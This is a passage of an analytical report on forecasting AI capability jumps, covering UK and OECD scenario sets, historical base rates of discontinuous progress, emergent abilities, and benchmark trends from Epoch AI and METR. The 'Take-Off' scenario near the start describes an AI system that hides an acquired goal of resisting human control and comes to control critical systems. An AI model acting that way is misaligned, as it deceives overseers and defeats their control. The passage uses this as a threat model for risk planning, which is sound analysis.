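Scenarios with the same AI capability can have very different outcomes. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. In the first, defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In the second, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, attackers usually have the advantage, and AI systems that have escaped control cause service outages. An assessor who worries only about sudden jumps in capability would miss the danger in "Open Frontier", where the harm comes from wide access and weak security.

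The scores are relative to what the authors consider plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, so the British set leaves out the stall that the OECD includes. A score of 5 means that AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks, which is still less than the OECD's superintelligence variant. One of the Office's key findings is that capabilities "will continue to increase", which holds in all five scenarios partly because the authors had already excluded a stall.

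The Office did not derive its scenarios from a single curve, and it warns that METR's measure may not reflect messier kinds of work. But its account of the trend is inconsistent. An appendix gives a doubling time of about seven months, while the introduction says that the time horizon rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about three months. A 12-hour horizon would grow to a working month in about a year at the faster rate and in a little over two years at the slower one. A "continuation" of current trends could therefore mean either rate, and the scenarios with that label, in which AI handles tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030, look cautious at both.

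"Take-Off" is the only scenario with a dramatic acceleration. From 2029, AI systems outperform experts at virtually every mental task because automated research has set off rapid self-improvement. During training, the leading system picked up a goal of resisting human control, which it hides. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race, and by 2030 the system controls critical systems. The public has access only to models about six months behind the best, so an assessor who tested public models would miss the most capable ones.

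"Take-Off" combines the fastest progress with the worst security and the least cooperation. This makes it a severe test, but a policy that fails it could have failed for any of those reasons. Because there is no second take-off scenario with strong security, officials can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of poor safeguards.

The set also lacks a scenario with high capability and low adoption, although the Office accepts that this could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a future close to this.

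Outside "Take-Off", the scenarios mention sudden breakthroughs only in short outlooks to 2040. In the outlook for "Slow Burn", slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" later. If current methods stop producing large gains, developers will keep looking for new ones, and organisations could be either better prepared for a discovery or caught off guard by it. In the outlook for "Transformation Economy", fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems far better than human experts.

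The "Slow Burn" warning is valuable because it contradicts the natural assumption that a slowdown makes AI safer. A few years of slow progress could lead a government to cut its testing teams just before a breakthrough. But both warnings concern the years after 2030, so an official who tests a policy only against the main scenarios won't encounter either surprise.

### From 32 combinations to five

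The Government Office for Science developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which dates from January 2024. Staff had prepared the set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and acknowledged that they might have missed some evidence.

That set had five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. The team defined two plausible, opposite extremes for each, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

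The team then checked every extreme against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

A single judgement in this process can remove many futures. If the team decides that two particular extremes can't occur together, it discards every combination containing both. The other three scales can still vary freely, so this removes 2³, or eight, of the 32 combinations. The judgement may well be right, but a mistake about one pair removes a quarter of the futures under consideration.

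The vote removed another eight combinations that had already passed the plausibility test. Officials can't work through 13 long scenarios in a workshop, so some selection is necessary, and diversity is a sensible criterion. But selecting for diversity rather than severity means that a disastrous scenario could be dropped because it was too similar to another one.

Before the 2026 update, two scenarios had the maximum capability score. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", anyone could obtain powerful open-source models, and accidents and misuse did serious harm. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a few companies controlled the systems, and the safety score was a fairly high 4. The Government Office for Science merged the two into "Take-Off" because they overlapped, and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. The set no longer includes a future in which the most capable AI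 is freely available to everyone, or one in which it is fairly safe.

The first set had left out largely favourable futures because its authors wanted officials to face hard problems. They also left out any action by the UK government, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The 2026 authors kept this second rule.

The two sets are almost two and a half years apart, much longer than Anthropic's six-month reassessment interval. Scenarios can be updated less often than a description of current models because they cover a range of outcomes. They still go out of date, and the Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario in 2026.

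### How departments use them

The Office suggests three exercises. In "backcasting", officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In "stress testing", they put a policy into each scenario and look for where it fails. The third exercise deals with low-probability, high-impact shocks.

The Department of Health and Social Care has tried stress testing. It assumed that AI would become advanced, because it wanted to focus on how the health system would use and govern such AI. It therefore dropped the two scenarios with slow progress and extended the other three further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to find gaps.

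This was a reasonable way to prepare for difficult futures, but it also reintroduced a judgement of likelihood. By taking advanced AI for granted, the department in effect gave the slow scenarios zero weight for its purposes. The method would equally allow another department to drop "Take-Off", perhaps because it seemed far-fetched.

A sudden jump in capability fits naturally in the exercise on shocks, where officials ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend broke, or something unexpected occurred. The Government Office for Science gives one example of each: safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses, large technology companies fall behind and don't catch up, and the whole world unexpectedly agrees on safety standards. A jump would count as a broken trend, but it is not among the examples, so a department would have to think of it unprompted.

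## How often technologies and language models have jumped

The OECD and British scenarios leave open how likely a jump is. An assessor who wants to omit jumps from a risk estimate usually needs a reason to think they are rare, and the most common reason is that they have been rare in the past.

### AI Impacts' search through history

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the main historical evidence, and Google DeepMind relies on it. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for steep graphs. They then looked for measures of progress with usable records, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They never finished examining about 50 of the suggestions.

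They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twelve of the trends had at least one jump that was worth more than a century of earlier progress and clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events caused all of these jumps. The first was the building of an Egyptian pyramid, and the last was the discovery of a superconductor in 1987.

The most famous jump came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosive power per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500 times that of TNT, which AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress. However, it isn't clear that they were more cost-effective than earlier explosives.

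The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time needed to send a short message, which had previously gone by ship, by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. A claim that a technology jumped therefore has to specify the measure, and AI progress can be measured in hundreds of ways.

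The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ships held the record for the fastest crossing until 1919. Planes were steadily getting faster but couldn't fly far enough to compete. When one had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace argues that people can sometimes see such a jump coming. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean at all, so anyone following rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that the speed record would leap as soon as rockets had the range. Similarly, an AI model that has every skill needed for a dangerous task except one could suddenly become able to do the task when it gains that skill.

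The study included two AI trends, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which had only two years of earlier data. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Grace describes chess progress as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. That jump is small by historical standards, but four years is eight times Anthropic's longest reporting interval.

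### Why the same data support "rare" and "not negligible"

The researchers found a large, clear jump in 32% of the trends they studied. This share is too high for technology in general because they were looking for jumps, and AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. The researchers also studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, but this bias is smaller.

The rate also depends heavily on what an assessor counts. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any one year. Such jumps accounted for 1.4% of new data points, which were mostly new records, and 14% of all the progress in an average trend. These figures differ because many trends barely moved for centuries, which adds many years but very little progress.

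Suppose AI developers set four new records a year. Over five years, the yearly rate gives a 0.5% chance of a large jump. The rate per record gives

1 − 0.986²⁰ ≈ 25%

If the search for dramatic cases inflated both rates tenfold, the corrected figures would be about 0.05% and 3%. The study is therefore consistent with both the claim that jumps are rare and the claim that they are a real possibility. The rate per record seems the better guide for a field as fast-moving as AI, although a new best score on a benchmark is usually a smaller event than a new tallest building.

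In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low", having verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It was also unconvinced by the arguments that AI would differ from other technologies, though it did not consider the matter closed. After the longer search, Grace wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

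None of these rates covers the jumps that matter most to an assessor. The ten-year threshold is too coarse to catch them, and AI Impacts excluded cases where a measure first rises from zero, since every invention would then count as an infinite jump. A dangerous ability that no earlier model had is one of those cases. AI Impacts replies that an important novelty should also move some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good answer for economic effects but a weaker one for harm, because the first model able to guide someone through making a biological weapon might not move any broad measure until someone used it.

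Shah and colleagues' argument is about fields where many people are working hard on the thing being measured. Data from AI Impacts give it some support. Counting jumps of all sizes, including doubtful ones, trends in product features such as the size of ships had an average of 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had an average of 0.3. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question for future work.

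The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth the loss of accuracy and payload until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. An AI skill that developers have neglected could jump in the same way when someone first trains a model for it.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, an assessor who has just found a jump should expect more fast progress and test again sooner.

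### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Pyramids and telegraphs are only loosely comparable to AI. Language models provide closer evidence, though researchers have disagreed about it since 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance as developers scale up their models, then rise well above chance past some threshold. Extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted this rise.

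Arithmetic is a well-known example of a sudden jump in language models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

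When a language model fails a test, people can wrongly conclude that models of its kind cannot learn the skill. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected its design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM without such a redesign, using about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3, and it beat chance.

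Wei and colleagues recognized that strict scoring might be hiding gradual gains. They re-examined six of the tasks and found that, as model size increased, even small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities while their scores stayed flat. But they couldn't predict from this the size at which scores would rise sharply. They also doubted that strict scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get exactly right.

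### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a correct answer needs L steps, the chance of a fully correct answer is about

p^L

The table applies this to a task with ten steps.

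| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

On a ten-step task, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 70% removes two mistakes on average, and so does raising it from 70% to 90%. The first improvement raises the chance of getting every step right by about 3 percentage points and the second by 32, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

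Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tried scored above chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a score of 0% cannot distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one. Models may therefore improve a good deal at dangerous skills while still scoring zero on tests of those skills.

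Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold, giving a model no credit until it rates the right answer above every wrong one, even if the gap has been narrowing for years. Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that multiple-choice grading and exact matching accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Google's LaMDA models appeared to jump on some of the multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers used a score that gives partial credit for the probability placed on the right answer.

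The researchers also deliberately made image-recognition models, which had not been known for sudden gains, appear to jump by giving credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly. Chance could explain some of the other cases. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and ten families of models, or nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few would probably look sudden by luck.

This is strong evidence that many reported jumps depended on the scoring. It doesn't rule out real jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues say so. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at their university, went further and used the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its account of the work. The experiments covered arithmetic, BIG-Bench and some small image models, which is too narrow a range to support that forecast.

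### Which score matters for risk

A dangerous task may be all-or-nothing, like the long plans that Shah and colleagues have in mind. If a ten-step attack fails unless every step succeeds, the jump in the last column of the table is a jump in danger, regardless of the values in the other columns.

An attacker who can retry and has a 3% chance per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Break-in attempts on computer systems are often cheap enough to repeat that many times, so the risk becomes serious well before the strict score is high. An attempt to make a pathogen costs more and may attract attention, so the strict score is a better guide to that risk.

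In both cases, an assessor who tracks accuracy on each step gets an earlier warning than one who waits for complete successes. But they still have to convert that accuracy into a forecast for the whole task, and small errors grow quickly. Suppose an assessor expects the next model to manage 93% per step and it manages 98%. On a task of 50 steps, it will succeed 36% of the time instead of the predicted 3%. An error of five percentage points per step has made the forecast for the task wrong by a factor of more than ten.

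### Predicting scores from computing power

In a 2024 study cited by Shah and colleagues, Owen extrapolated overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench across a tenfold rise in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues describe the computing power used in training runs as growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months, so the errors over a six-month window may well be smaller. Owen also found that performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

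Shah and colleagues found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%. These include GPT-3's on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4's on a task that researchers had picked because language models did poorly on it. In both cases, training computation had increased roughly tenfold or more.

A typical family of language models comes in only three to five sizes, so a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto addressed this problem in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by combining 77 models from 21 families and comparing their scores on eight standard tests. A single common factor, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within each family, this factor rose smoothly with computing power.

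Ruan and colleagues then took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, fitted a curve to the weaker models' scores, and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. The next table compares forecasts based on computing power alone with those based on the common factors. The errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, calculated from the squared errors that Ruan and colleagues report.

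| Task | Error using computing power | Error using common factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The common factors cut the errors by roughly half or more. In May 2024 the team also published its prediction formulas for models that did not yet exist. That September it tested the formulas on 20 new models, and they predicted the results well, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted after the results were known.

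To use the method, risk assessors need the new model's scores on ordinary tests, so the model must already exist, or they must forecast its general capability first. The method is most useful for estimating a skill that is expensive or dangerous to test directly. The amount of computing power is known before training starts, but it was the worse predictor, partly because some developers get much more out of it than others. Ruan and colleagues worked mostly with simple prompting and did not cover heavy fine-tuning or models that do a lot of computation while answering, which became much more important from late 2024.

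### What work since 2025 has changed

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a later paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study that Shah and colleagues cite as evidence of smooth progress. The original team had predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Lourie and colleagues examined each task separately and found that only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably.

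Both results can be right, because irregularities in single tasks tend to cancel out when averaged. The second result matters more to an assessor worried about a particular dangerous skill.

Scores did not jump on all of the other 28 tasks. On some, they were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved, so 61% is not an estimate of how often abilities jump. Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in method could alter the pattern. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study's set-up but followed a clean curve in another's. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better measurement may solve some of these problems.

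*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion that December, with a simple formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps reconcile the two. It notes in its overview of the field that such formulas often work under controlled conditions, but that later training can shift scores substantially without changing the computing power used in the main run. A developer comparing its own models, all built the same way, can therefore forecast better than an outsider comparing models from several companies, but it may lose that advantage when it changes its methods.

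Fine-tuning may help assessors anticipate new abilities. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that a little of this extra training can bring out abilities that smaller models have but don't display. An assessor could use this to look for a dangerous skill in a small model before its developer builds a large one.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the boldest claim so far, that forecasters can predict emergence in an individual training run and attach reliable error ranges. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Since 2022, however, researchers have increasingly asked the more practical question of which tasks they can forecast and under what conditions. An assessor needs that answer more than a verdict on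 whether emergence is real.

### What would settle the base rate

To estimate how often technology in general jumps, researchers would have to draw trends at random from a list fixed in advance and record steps of every size. Grace lists a more random sample and the full distribution of step sizes as open questions. If steps were measured in months as well as centuries, assessors could look up how often progress had exceeded a buffer of a given length.

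To estimate how often language models jump, researchers would need a public log of the forecasts that came true as well as the surprises. Developers could agree on a fixed list of skills, publish a predicted range for each one before testing a new model, and then publish every result. If there were no jumps in 150 independent forecasts, an observer could be 95% confident that the rate of jumps was below about 2% per forecast.

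Testing ten skills on 15 models would produce 150 forecasts, but they would not be independent. If one common factor drives most of the differences between models, as Ruan and colleagues found, the ten skills will tend to rise together, and the 150 forecasts will provide little more evidence than 15 would. A jump in that factor would also raise many skills at once, but Shah and colleagues' plan can handle a sudden gain only if it is confined to a narrow skill.

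## What benchmark results since late 2024 show about jumps

Until developers keep such a log, the nearest substitute is to apply one rule to results that are already public. Let a jump be a new model that beats the earlier trend by more than six months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic allows up to six months between risk reports, so a lead of that size means that a whole interval's progress came early. For a score that rises in a straight line,

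lead = (actual score − score predicted by the earlier trend) / earlier rate of progress

For a measure that doubles at regular intervals, such as METR's task time horizon, the lead is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(actual / predicted).

A model far ahead of the previous trend may have jumped on one test and be ordinary on others. It may have jumped on many tests at once, which is the kind of surprise that Google DeepMind's safety plan is least suited to. Or the trend may have become steeper, so that each new model is further ahead of the old trend than the one before, though no single release stands out. It takes several later models to tell a jump from a steeper trend, because the lead over the old trend stays about the same after a jump but keeps growing if the trend is steeper.

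### How steady progress can look like a leap

Most benchmarks exaggerate progress in the middle of their range and hide it at both ends. Ho and colleagues built this into the method behind Epoch AI's index of general capability. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and modelled the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose α is 1 and each new model is two units more capable than the last. As capability rises from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three units above it, the score rises from 5% to 27%, then 73%, then 95%. The middle step adds 46 percentage points and the other two add 22 each, although capability increased by the same amount each time. Near the top, another two units might add only a point or two, so a real jump in capability can be hard to see on a saturated benchmark.

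Because the method places many benchmarks on one scale, Ho and colleagues can compare models that were never run on the same ones. They don't have to assume that progress is smooth over time, so the index can show a jump if there is one.

Delays between building and releasing a model also distort the public record. METR (2026) wrote its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so a plot of public releases would date that step almost seven weeks late. If a company releases models rarely, its progress will also appear in public as a series of jumps, even if it is steady internally.

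### December 2024: leaps on single tests

The most famous recent jumps came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and o3 scored 75.7%. A straight line through the first two scores would not reach 75.7% until more than 50 years later, so o3's result would pass even AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

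That comparison overstates the jump, though. OpenAI's o1-preview had already solved about a fifth of the puzzles that September, and programs built specially for the puzzles had passed 50% in a contest, on a different hidden set. The score also depended on the effort setting, and the same o3 model reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. An assessor who compared one model at low effort with the next at high effort would count the effect of the extra computing power as progress.

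The other leap was on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had published the month before. Earlier models had solved under 2% of them, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The rule can't be applied here because a month-old test has no trend. The version of o3 released in April 2025 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

Both tests have since lost most of their value for detecting jumps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzles, so even a much more capable model could score only slightly higher on either.

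### A leap across many tests, then a steeper line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the best data on whether those gains were general. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-holders among older models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first line rises about 6 index points a year and the second 14.

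The table applies the rule to some of the reasoning models that held the record. The leads are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and lines, with the old line extended past its last model.

| Model | Release | Index | Lead over the old line | Lead over the new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 8 months | −0.6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 16 months | 1.4 months |
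| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 20 months | 1.2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 22 months | 0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 24 months | −0.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 35 months | 1.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 35 months | 0.4 months |

By the rule, o1 was a jump across many tests. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% range for its score, o1 is about a year ahead, so error in the score doesn't change that result. o1's score is also above the 90% range that Epoch AI's old line gives for the next record-holder at that date.

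The size of the jump is much less certain. Epoch AI's old line includes several models that came out after the first reasoning models, and a strict test would use only earlier ones. Only five models had held the record before September 2024, and a line through them rises 2.3 points a year, which puts o1 more than five years ahead. But one of the five, GPT-4, came out almost a year before the other four. AI Impacts would not call such a sparse trend robust, so sixteen months is the more cautious figure.

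Since then the lead over the old line has more than doubled, which a single jump would not produce. The two lines together suggest a jump of about nine months' progress in September 2024 and a slope more than twice as steep afterwards. None of the thirteen record-holders on the new line was more than 1.5 months ahead of it, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. But the line has also been fairly accurate for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Extended past its data, the line reaches 166 in late September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

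Six months of progress on the new line equals about 13 months on the old one.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, estimating progress of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. The first reasoning model came out five months later, so on this estimate progress may have started to speed up before the jump. Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's task time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Progress became faster in 2024 in all of these analyses, but there were too few record-setting models to determine the month.

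The speed-up may not be as general as a single index suggests. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for it in four measures and found it in three, all focused on programming and mathematics. Developers train models heavily in those fields because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up in the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, on which models work without external tools. But that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone undetected.

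Progress also remains uneven across skills within a single model. Lee gives Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 on the software version. A company's new model could set an overall record and still trail a rival's older model in the skill that most worries an assessor.

### METR's task time horizons

METR's task time horizon has the longest history of any widely used measure for AI agents. At 50% reliability, it was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

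The next table measures the horizons against the old trend, starting at one hour in mid-March 2025 and doubling every seven months.

| Date | Longest horizon | Old trend's prediction | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.3 hours | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.9 hours | 14 months |
| April 2026 | 17 hours | 3.6 hours | 16 months |
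| November 2026 | 27 hours, on new tasks | 7.4 hours | 13 months |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The April figure comes from Globaia, an educational site that mentions METR's warning about values above 16 hours.

The best candidate for a jump is Opus 4.6. Released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, it made progress that would have taken almost nine months at the old rate, which put it about six months further ahead of the old trend. But METR's 95% range for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range it had barely improved on Opus 4.5, and at the top it was more than two and a half years ahead of the old trend. The tests were nearly saturated. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A 12-hour horizon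 therefore rested on a handful of long tasks, some with guessed completion times.

METR's new tasks fixed this, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier figures. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean one doubling every eight months, which is slower than the historical trend, but Kinniment and colleagues estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two figures conflict only if an hour on the new tasks is as hard for a model as an hour on the old ones, which isn't a safe assumption. The fall in the lead from 16 to 13 months is therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

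METR had changed its task set once before, in January 2026. METR (2026) combined new estimates for recent models with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with both task sets. This is reassuring about the long-run trend, but METR couldn't fully compare the two sets because it had not retested the oldest models.

Even within one task set, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability improved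 steadily, horizons would grow quickly up to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, yet horizons have since grown faster, so the acceleration in ability is, if anything, greater than the raw figures suggest.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its longest tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, their times would understate how long an ordinary expert needs, and the doubling time itself could be wrong. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but a similar percentage rise for every model would not change the doubling time.

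The doubling time shortened in stages, which fits a steepening trend better than a jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest estimate, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. ryan_greenblatt had thought that 8-hour horizons were possible by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded training on checkable tasks. They did, and also completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress "didn't involve any very large jumps". This is fairly good evidence that progress is approximately continuous, because the possible jump had been described in advance.

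Forecasters have found it easier to predict that time horizons will grow than to predict how long they will get. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March she thought her guess was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, though it was measured on tasks that didn't exist in January.

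### A doubled rate at one company

METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index to compare progress before and after October 2025 and found that the rate had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Six months of work at Anthropic would therefore bring between about eight and 18 months of progress at the old rate. If the rate has doubled, every six months adds a six-month lead over the old trend, which is as large as a jump, without a sudden gain from any single model.

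Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the finding as a sustained change of pace, and METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of it. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, wondered whether the change might be partly a jump. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different groups of models and found that a jump alone would not fit the points, but that they also fit a substantial jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

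The published points are not enough to tell whether the rate of progress has doubled or part of the gain was a one-off. The error bars are large, METR could not publish most of its best evidence, and a company that introduces a larger model gets a one-off gain as well as any lasting change. The difference matters for the next risk report. If the rate has doubled, the next six months should bring a full year's progress at the old rate, but if part of the gain was a one-off, they should bring closer to ten months' progress. Two or three more models would probably show which is right, if outsiders can see the scores.

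dprkay also suspects that such indices may favour straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If so, a jump could partly disappear into the scale.

### How far the trend reaches outside the tests

Gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests of judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

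Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because the internal figures measure messier work in a different way. More tellingly, Naam observed that the gap had widened between June and October, which suggests that faster growth in benchmark horizons had not been matched by equally fast growth at work.

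This should reassure an assessor about some risks more than others. A model can improve at finding software flaws as fast as it improves at the benchmarks, because the results can be checked, but it may improve more slowly at running a long covert operation, which involves more judgement.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* is closer to ordinary paid work, and the latest increase in its scores looks more like a jump than anything in METR's data. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists over 6,000 hours of professional work in total, or about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

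*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores for the following months, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the last three.

| Model | Model's release | Automation rate |
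|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% |
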